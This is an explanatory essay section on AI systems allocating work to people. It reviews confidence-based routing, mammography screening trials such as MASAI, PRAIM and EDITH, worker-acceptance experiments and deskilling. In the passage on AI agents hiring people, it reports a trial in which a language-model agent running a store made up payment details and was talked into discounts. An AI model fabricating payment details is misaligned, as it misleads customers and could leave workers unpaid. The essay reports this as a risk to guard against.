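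Even with better signals, more accurate AI systems will leave fewer errors for people to correct, so the possible gain will shrink. The router will also have to be more selective, because the AI would have got more of the possible referrals right. Correcting the remaining errors could still be very valuable if they are serious.

A convincing test would use a current model and fix the confidence signal and threshold in advance. Professionals in the field would receive only the referred cases. The test would cover several kinds of task, including deception, with some of them not used in designing the router. It would also have to be large, since Xu and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a gain the size of Jain and colleagues' takes about 1,500 items.

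If the router captured a substantial share of the opportunity on most tasks, say a third, that would be strong evidence that language models can allocate work well. If it captured almost none while the opportunity remained several points, confidence would be a poor basis for allocation outside narrow tasks such as fact-checking. People should also allocate the same cases, which none of the three studies had them do, because a router that misses most of the opportunity could still allocate cases better than a person.

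## Breast screening: an AI decides how many radiologists read each mammogram

Routing has added little to the accuracy of language models, but AI systems that read medical images have a better record. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, one such system decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). Unlike in the earlier image experiments, radiologists worked under this allocation with real patients, and the researchers then counted the cancers found over the next two years.

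### Two radiologists for every mammogram

Most organized screening programs in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting or another expert usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, double reading improves accuracy and keeps recalls low but takes a great deal of labor.

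Nearly all of that labor goes into reading the mammograms of healthy women. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Xinhua news story, that about 2.1 million women attend screening in Britain each year and that fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer. At two readings each, that is more than four million readings a year.

Double reading also misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers are often more advanced and harder to treat. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. If a cheaper way of reading mammograms were unsafe, the number of interval cancers should rise.

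### One mammogram's path through the trial

In MASAI's AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with 10 for the highest risk of cancer. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images to help the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

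Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results for 105,915 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
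| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened. In an earlier analysis of the trial, the AI group required 44% less reading. That is close to the maximum reduction of about half that this design allowed, because every mammogram still had at least one reader.

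### How much worse would have been acceptable?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the numbers are small enough for chance to matter. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI-supported method narrowly passed because 18% is below the margin of 20%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

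The range includes no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's headline and some experts who commented on the trial treated it as if it had. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and differences of that size could be due to chance. The trial provides strong evidence that the new method is not much worse than double reading, and suggestive evidence that it is better.

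### Separating the routing from the marks

MASAI changed both the number of radiologists reading each mammogram and the information they saw. These changes probably had opposite effects on the number of cancers found. Removing a second radiologist cannot reveal a cancer that two would have missed, so the extra cancers almost certainly came from the software's marks or from radiologists looking harder at images they knew were high-risk. Sending some mammograms to only one radiologist saved labor, but that radiologist may have missed some cancers that a second would have caught.

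The trial can't show how many cancers MASAI's routing loses, because no group of women had two radiologists reading every mammogram with the AI's marks. Other data allow a rough estimate. In *Performance across different versions*, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with the version of Transpara that MASAI used. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) found that German radiologists reading alone caught about 87% of the cancers that a screening program found by double reading. If a single reader also misses 13% of the low-scoring cancers, MASAI's routing would lose a little under 2% of the cancers found at screening. The loss would be larger if low-scoring cancers are also harder for people to see, which seems likely, but it would still be much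 smaller than the 29% gain.

MASAI compared machine allocation with a fixed policy of two readers for everyone, not with allocation by humans. The trial is therefore good evidence that software can decide which mammograms need a second reader, but it doesn't show that radiologists would have chosen worse.

### Letting the AI settle the clear cases

Every mammogram in MASAI had a human reader. Leibig and colleagues proposed a design, called decision referral, in which an AI would settle some cases alone. The AI classifies a mammogram as normal if its score is below a lower threshold, and as suspicious if its score is above an upper one. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's assessment.

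They simulated this on past mammograms from two German screening sites that had not supplied training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | about 89.8% | about 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two together did better than either alone. This is complementarity, as in the insurance example. The AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms. On the cases it settled, its AUROC was 0.982, far above the 0.5 to 0.7 that language models scored when judging their own work.

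The simulation counted the AI's confident verdicts as final and assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as well as they had read the full mix, both generous assumptions. It also left out interval cancers, so it could not measure how well the AI or the radiologists detected cancers that double reading had missed. Vara, the company developing the software, funded the work and employed several of its authors.

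### What German radiologists did with it

Vara's product then went into use at 12 German screening sites, in a version that left every decision to people. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women there in the PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw the alert only after forming their own opinion, which made them less likely to follow the software uncritically.

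The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and doctors later found 204 cancers among these women. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156, more than half. Nobody yet knew whether these rejections were correct or led to missed cancers. Real radiologists did not behave as the simulation had assumed.

Overall, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate. But PRAIM was not a randomized trial, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, including those that would have triggered the safety net. They switched because the old software made it easier to zoom in on all four images together and to share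 notes at consensus meetings.

When these radiologists chose how to divide the work, they used the AI mostly where they needed it least and gave up the alerts on the cases where an alert could have found a cancer. The software's design encouraged this habit, so it is not clear evidence of poor metaknowledge. But it shows that people may divide work by convenience, which an experiment that pays for correct answers would not reveal.

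The habit also distorted the comparison by sending more of the cancers to the control group. Before any correction, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher. Eisemann and colleagues reached their figure of 17.6% by giving the most weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of being read with or without AI. The method held up under several checks, but the result still depends on a statistical correction, which MASAI's does not.

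### When nobody looks

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal. A Spanish study called AITIC tested such a design with 31,301 women. The AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto reports the results, which appeared in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

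| | Share of mammograms nobody reads | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | None | 5.0 → 6.4 | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| PRAIM | None | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| PRAIM, calculated | 57% | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.3% |
| AITIC | About two-thirds | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |

The first number in each pair is for double reading without AI. MASAI's recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes that analysis.

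In each case, the AI-supported method found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, however many mammograms radiologists left unread. This suggests that the gain comes from helping radiologists with suspicious images, and that having people read the least suspicious ones adds little. The effect on recalls was less consistent. In Spain, seven more women per 1,000 had to return for tests. About one of the seven had cancer, which is roughly the usual proportion among recalled women, but the other six went through worry and extra tests although they were healthy.

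PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists add when they read mammograms tagged normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these mammograms, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. Perhaps the tag made radiologists look less closely, since they typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on an untagged one. Their habit of switching software could also explain the difference. If the control group's figure is closer to the truth, leaving these mammograms unread would miss one cancer for about every 8,000 women screened, while the safety net and the AI's other effects would lead to about eight extra detections.

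These counts include only cancers found at screening. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear later, as an interval cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 13,896 examinations, with cancer cases deliberately overrepresented. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 5, 54% of all examinations would have gone unread, including those of 1.6% of the cancers found at screening and 24.3% of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had already missed those interval cancers, so leaving their examinations unread would be no worse for them than current practice, but it would remove any chance of a radiologist finding them earlier.

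*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a newer Norwegian study, in which Moshina and colleagues examined 30,724 scans made with tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. They found that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Like the earlier Norwegian study, this was a calculation from past cases.

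*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes designs in which the AI also recalls women whose mammograms score highest, without a radiologist's agreement. That is harder to justify as a way of saving labor, because few mammograms score so high and a person can check them with little work.

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers' warning that programs would need extra quality checks if radiologists no longer saw a large share of the images. Gommers and colleagues' trial is not evidence for the Spanish design, and Gommers told ecancer that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Rules that require two human readers would also have to change before programs could adopt the design.

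An AI's score can create work for people as well as remove it. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women at high risk despite a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" than those who didn't. The AI had selected both groups, so the result shows that the scan helped, but not that the AI selected women better than a doctor would have.

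### Who drew the line?

These studies all fit the third position. In each one, the AI chose how many people would read a particular mammogram, but people chose the rule. In Sweden, MASAI gave a second reader only to mammograms that scored 10. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the Spanish investigators planned for people to read only those scoring above 7. A mammogram with a score of 7 would have had one reader in Sweden and none in Spain.

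The people who set these rules usually started from a target for accuracy or for the share of mammograms in each group, rather than from the harm of a missed cancer. Leibig and colleagues chose thresholds that would find as many cancers as possible without lowering the radiologists' specificity. PRAIM set its thresholds to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and place 1.5% in the safety net. Fixed shares are easy to explain and help with staffing, but they leave unstated how much a missed cancer matters.

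PRAIM's figures allow a rough estimate of what such a threshold implies. For each cancer they found among mammograms tagged normal, two radiologists would spend about 90 to 170 hours reading, at an average of 39 seconds per reading. The lower figure uses the control group's detection rate and the higher one uses the AI group's. The radiologists would also recall 45 to 95 women who turned out not to have cancer. Leaving these mammograms unread means judging that finding one more cancer isn't worth that much time and worry. Many people would agree, particularly if the radiologists could save more lives elsewhere, but others would not, perhaps including some of the women whose mammograms go unread. These figures are averages, and reading the mammograms just below the threshold would take less time per cancer found because they carry more risk than most.

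As with the insurer's threshold, a software update can change which mammograms get two readers. In *Performance across different versions*, a newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A program that kept MASAI's rule would send more of these cancers to two readers. Whether the update adds to radiologists' workload depends on how many healthy women's mammograms also move up to 10. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM.

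The new British trial, EDITH, gave patients a say in one of these decisions. Its researchers consulted patient and public representatives on how many extra recalls would be acceptable and settled on no more than two per 1,000 women, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The Spanish design, with seven extra recalls per 1,000, would exceed that limit.

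### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

The most serious medical objection is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. The woman then goes through treatment she did not need. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, because some cases never become dangerous.

PRAIM's results support this objection. The extra cancers found, one per 1,000 women, were about 60% DCIS and 40% invasive, and the increase in invasive cancer alone was small enough to be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of the DCIS cases would have become invasive by the next screening, so finding them early could still help. They accept that only years of follow-up can show how many.

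MASAI looks better on this point. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and concludes that this suggests a real benefit.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to matter. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of nearly equal size, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining difference of 65 may be due to chance. The rest reflects either cancers still undiagnosed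 in the control group or cancers in the AI group that would never have harmed anyone, and the totals can't show how much each contributes.

They also make the AI group's sensitivity look better, because every extra cancer found counts as a success. If the AI group had had only as many cancers as the control group, its 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of about 77%, roughly halfway between the two published figures. The next round of screening should help show whether the AI found dangerous cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group than in the control group.

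Other objections concern whether the result applies elsewhere. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Experience matters more in this design than in double reading because only one radiologist reads most women's mammograms, and that radiologist may also carry more of the blame for a missed cancer. PRAIM used machines from five manufacturers, which partly addresses the objection about equipment, and it did not exclude inexperienced radiologists. However, it kept both readers for each mammogram.

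### Cost and the British trial

MASAI's researchers have not yet shown that the method saves money. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), says the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness. Miranda Gómez expects that, after an initial investment, earlier detection could reduce spending on advanced treatment. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that studies of cost-effectiveness and later screening rounds would follow.

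A program that cuts readings by 44% still has to pay for the software, and for tests and treatment when it finds more cancers, so its costs don't necessarily fall by 44%. The readings it drops are also the quicker ones. At PRAIM's average reading times, the 57% of mammograms tagged normal would take only about 43% of radiologists' reading time. But many programs are mainly short of radiologists, so freeing their time may be worth more than their wages suggest.

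EDITH should provide better answers. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will receive invitations. For each clinic day, chance determines which of three methods radiologists and other trained readers use:

- two people read every mammogram without AI
- one person reads it, and an AI then takes the place of the second reader
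- an AI scores it first, and one person reads it if the risk is low or two if it is high

The third method closely resembles MASAI's but also sends every mammogram with a very high score to a further panel or expert. A person will read every image in all three groups. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that AI may lead to more recalls and that they can opt out of having AI examine their images.

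Some evidence already supports the second method. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes a British analysis of 115,973 past scans in which using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. But nobody acted on the AI's findings at the time. In a clinic, people would have to agree to recall the women the AI flagged, and PRAIM's radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw.

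EDITH will improve on MASAI by testing several AI systems, randomly assigning one to each of about 30 screening centers, and by measuring the cost of all three methods. It still won't separate the effect of routing from the effect of help with detection, because readers in the third group will know the AI's result and no group has two people reading every mammogram with that result. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028, and counting interval cancers will take about three more years. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

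## Do people accept work assigned by an AI?

Allocating work accurately helps an organization little if the people who receive the work resent it, quit or stop trying. In short experiments, most people have accepted work from an AI or a robot, and some have done it better or enjoyed it more. But some Uber drivers dislike working for an algorithm. These results are easier to reconcile if we separate who assigns the work from pay, surveillance, pace and the chance to refuse, all of which software can also control.

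### Twenty pictures from an AI

In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, the AI didn't assign work to anyone. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 196 online workers a similar task, but an AI chose the pictures for some of them. It did so by comparing the confidence of two models, one that sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats, and one that predicted when a person would be right.

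Each participant classified 20 pictures. One group knew that an AI was passing them pictures, and also saw five that the AI had already labeled. Another group received pictures from the same selection without knowing about the AI. A control group received pictures drawn at random from the whole set.

| | Delegated, people knew | Delegated, people didn't know | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
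| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Delegation raised the joint accuracy of people and AI to 80.0%, from 75.8% for the AI alone. The AI would have got only 60% of the delegated pictures right. The earlier formula for the gain from referral implies that the AI delegated about 17% of the pictures.

Knowing about the AI made no detectable difference. The pictures themselves did, because the AI chose ones that people tend to get right.

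Hemmer and colleagues argue that self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task well, explains the rise in satisfaction. In their statistical model, the informed group's lead in satisfaction shrinks from 0.34 points to 0.05 once self-efficacy is accounted for. Its lead in accuracy shrinks much less, from about 3.4 pictures out of 20 to 3.0. But participants rated their self-efficacy after finishing the task, so doing well may have made them confident, rather than confidence helping them do well. In addition, one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied they were with their performance, which is close to asking how capable they felt.

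This is encouraging for an allocator that predicts what people are good at. Xu and colleagues' tests suggest that an AI that simply hands over the cases it finds hard may give people cases they find hard too. A day of such cases could lower people's confidence for the same reason that the delegated pictures raised it. Accuracy and satisfaction also happened to rise together in the picture study, whereas managers in Collins and colleagues' experiment had to trade accuracy against enjoyment.

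The task took about ten minutes and paid $1.50. Participants weren't at risk of losing a career or a favorite part of their job. No group received work from a human manager, so the experiment can't show whether people would rather have an AI or a person allocate their work.

### The same list from a person or a machine

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, did make that comparison, in a warehouse in the Chinese retailer Alibaba's network. The software divided work among people, not between people and an AI, so the experiment is evidence about how workers react to an allocator but not about the mix of cases an AI would leave them.

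The workers collected the items on a "pick list" from shelves, usually about 20 at a time. For 15 days, half of them got each list from a human distributor, and the other half got it from a machine by scanning a bar code. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that there were only 50 workers and that an algorithm set the lists for both groups.

Workers who used the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and were 16% to 18% more productive. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers had similar results. The gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness, perhaps because they suspected a human distributor would have favorites.

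Both arrangements were new to the workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. The result may reflect their dislike of a person who seems to choose their work more than any liking for algorithms. Pick lists are also fairly interchangeable, unlike insurance claims. An insurance adjuster who is good with grieving families may want a supervisor to notice that, and might find an impartial machine less fair.

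### Letting a robot make the plan

People might still want a say in who does what. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected them to. In their laboratory, 24 people recruited around a university campus each built a Lego model with a human assistant and a robot that fetched parts. Each participant tried three arrangements:

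- the participant assigned every task
- the participant chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest
- the robot assigned every task

People preferred to let the robot assign all the work, and having more control made them less willing to work with the robot again. The researchers had predicted that people would most like having the robot assign only some of the work.

One likely reason is that planning was a chore. Participants needed about five minutes to assign all the tasks and about two to choose their own, while the robot planned everything in 30 seconds. Participants also tended to give themselves too much of the work. In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place. People valued the person more than the robot, but giving the robot authority over the plan improved their opinion of it more than giving the person the same authority did.

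Participants gave up a tedious planning job for a quarter of an hour, which is very different from accepting a permanent boss. Few people care who does a task like fetching a bag of Lego, and the participants had no seniority or professional pride at stake. The robot also decided the order of the tasks in all three arrangements, so nobody experienced full human control.

### When managers know more than the algorithm

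The warehouse experiment kept the allocation rule the same and changed only who seemed to apply it. When an organization replaces a manager with software, the rule usually changes too, and the new one may be worse.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied such a change at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In 2023, managers assigned cases to 39 legal analysts and an algorithm assigned them to another 56. Together, the analysts had 1,405 cases against companies. The algorithm spread the work more evenly and took account of which cases were close to a legal deadline.

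By the end of the year, analysts had finished about 40% of the cases managers assigned, and the share was about five percentage points lower for cases the algorithm assigned. The evidence for a real difference is moderate, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so analysts don't seem to have sacrificed quality for speed on the cases managers assigned.

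Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the gap to what managers knew about their staff. Managers could give complex cases to experienced analysts, and they had some idea of who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the agency's records didn't show. The experiment may overstate how well managers assign work, because they had fewer analysts to think about than usual.

The researchers also suggest that workers may see evenly divided workloads as fairer. If so, workers could prefer the allocator whose assignments lead to lower output. An organization would need to measure both output and perceived fairness to notice this tradeoff.

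### What else the software controls

On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, assignment comes bundled with pay and monitoring, so it is hard to tell what workers object to. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which these workers drove longer hours for lower earnings, and cases in which workers under algorithmic management gamed the system, disengaged or organized against it. Hemmer and colleagues cite a study in which Uber drivers disliked working for an algorithm. None of this shows that drivers would object to software that only matched them with passengers, if the pay was good.

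Dong and colleagues isolated pay in an experiment. They hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness and motivation |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled player | 29 cents | Baseline |
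| A skilled player advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| A rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The players had also rated themselves, and those ratings would have earned them about 28 cents a round on average. The rule-based AI paid far less, yet players didn't clearly feel less fairly treated or less motivated than under a human manager. They saw a low rating from a person as unfair but were less bothered by the same rating from this AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people find a judgment less disrespectful when it comes from an impersonal system.

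But players felt less fairly treated and less motivated under the AI that paid 11 cents, perhaps because it paid so little or because its ratings made less sense to them. The players were mostly young men who couldn't talk to each other, and the experiment took about 40 minutes. Real drivers can compare earnings and organize, so an employer might not get away with the same pay cut for long.

Being monitored by an AI may affect people separately from being assigned work by one. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), a field experiment on AI feedback about employees' performance, found that the AI's analysis raised productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI lowered productivity. In Hemmer's experiment, where the AI only passed people pictures, telling them about the AI had no such effect. People may mind being judged by an AI more than being given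 work by one, though the Minecraft players took an AI's judgment calmly.

Software can also set the pace of work, strictly or gently. For some cases, the Peruvian algorithm suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. These dates raised on-time completion by about four percentage points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. A person might accept such a date but resent software that starts the next job as soon as the last one ends.

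Being able to refuse gives workers some protection against bad assignments. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) reports that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from an algorithm's instructions on 5.8% of packages. These departures slowed packing overall, but packers made some of them because they had information the algorithm lacked and had found a better solution. An employer that banned all departures would lose those corrections too. Workers also need to be able to refuse without a significant penalty. If an adjuster loses a bonus for returning a claim to the software, few claims will come back, and the employer may mistake that for agreement.

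### How much leadership do people want from an AI?

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life. When asked how far the AI should lead if they did the task together, the average answer was 2.65, slightly below the middle of a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The typical respondent would therefore accept a good deal of AI leadership but not full control.

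Respondents trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a human working with an AI (3.43). In 15% of cases they wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. Their answers depended heavily on the kind of task. For communication, such as translation, they wanted the AI to do everything in 25% of cases, compared with 11% for work and 10% for mental health.

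People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the task. But after the researchers accounted for trust and other factors, wanting to collaborate made no difference to how much of the task people would hand over. So someone may want an agent to do most of the work and still want to be involved.

Many respondents wanted what Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming" it. In written answers, 66% asked the AI for help or advice and 48% asked it to do the task, with some asking for both. Only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. These answers are clearer evidence that people want shared work than that they want a final veto, although they may have taken a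 veto for granted.

All respondents had used AI, and 62% had a positive attitude toward it, so the general public may be warier. More importantly, they were imagining an agent that worked for them. Someone who is happy to let an agent lead when booking a vacation might object to an agent that decides when they have to work. The survey also cites an earlier audit of 844 occupational tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

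### When an agent does the hiring

In all these experiments, people were responsible for the software and guaranteed the pay. An AI agent that hires people for its own tasks could weaken that guarantee. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial in which a language-model agent ran a small store for a month. The agent made up payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

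Customers can benefit from some of these mistakes, but workers would be more exposed to harm. A person who inspected a roof for such an agent might wait for a payment that never arrives, or find that someone more persuasive got twice the fee for the same job. The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose, such as setting the money aside before work starts, would help with the missing payment, but less with an agent that offers everyone too little. If people react to low pay from an agent as mildly as the Minecraft players did, complaints may not reliably reveal the underpayment.

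### Acceptance and legitimacy

Workers can accept an arrangement that isn't legitimate, and vice versa. They accept it if they go along with it, perhaps gladly. It is legitimate if they have good reason to go along with it, knowing how it works and who gains from it, and have a real chance to object.

The Minecraft players reported that their pay was similarly fair at 18 cents and at 29 cents, so an employer couldn't rely on such reports to detect underpayment. The reports don't prove that the pay was fair or unfair, because nobody established what an attempt at a pickaxe was worth, and the human managers may have been generous.

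People can also object to a fair arrangement, as the warehouse workers did. Those who received their lists from a person rated the process as much less fair than those who received them from an algorithm, although the rule was the same. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that the benefit came from workers' belief in the algorithm's fairness, not from fairer assignments. The workers were paid by the hour, so those who trusted the algorithm did at least 15% more work for the same pay.

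An insurer that wants to allocate work legitimately therefore needs more than a satisfaction survey. Adjusters should be able to learn why they are assigned particular claims, turn down an assignment without penalty, and reach a person who can correct mistakes. They should also share in the gains if the software makes them more productive. Platform workers' legal rights, which a later section covers, can secure some of these conditions.

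These experiments were too short to show how people feel after years of such work. Hemmer's lasted ten minutes, the main warehouse experiment 15 days and the Peruvian one about five months. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and robots and found little research on how such teams develop over the long term. Satisfaction could fade once the novelty wears off or an adjuster realizes that the easy claims won't come back. Employers could also respond to faster work by raising targets, which would change what workers had agreed to.

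A better test would run for at least a year in a real workplace. Some adjusters would receive claims from software and others from a supervisor, with the same mix of claims and the same pay in both groups. A third group would receive the claims the software chose for people, so researchers could separate the effect of the allocator from the effect of the work. The researchers would track resignations, refusals, earnings and complaints as well as satisfaction, and check whether targets rose.

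## What happens to human skill when the machine picks the cases

An insurance adjuster may be glad to have an AI take the routine claims and still be worse at the job a year later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among operators of automated industrial plants. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct again. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automatic system for years may be inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally.

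Letting software assign cases can affect human skill in three ways. People stop practicing on the cases the machine keeps. The cases they still get are an unusual mix, which can shift their sense of what is normal. And beginners lose the easy cases they would have learned on.

Routing by difficulty reduces the number of claims people practice on and skews the mix they see. In the example of 1,000 claims, an AI that catches half its own errors refers 100 claims, so the adjuster loses nine-tenths of their practice. The AI would get 50% of the referred claims wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. A trainee sees the same unrepresentative selection. If the software referred 100 claims at random instead, practice would shrink just as much, but the mix would stay normal.

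The usual argument for routing cases by difficulty is that routine work wastes skilled people's time. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a 60% rise in the workload of academic radiologists in the United States between 2008 and 2020. That rise is a good reason to take normal mammograms away from them. But Bainbridge warned that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones.

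### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would cause clinicians to lose skills. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible growths, and ran it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95%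 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

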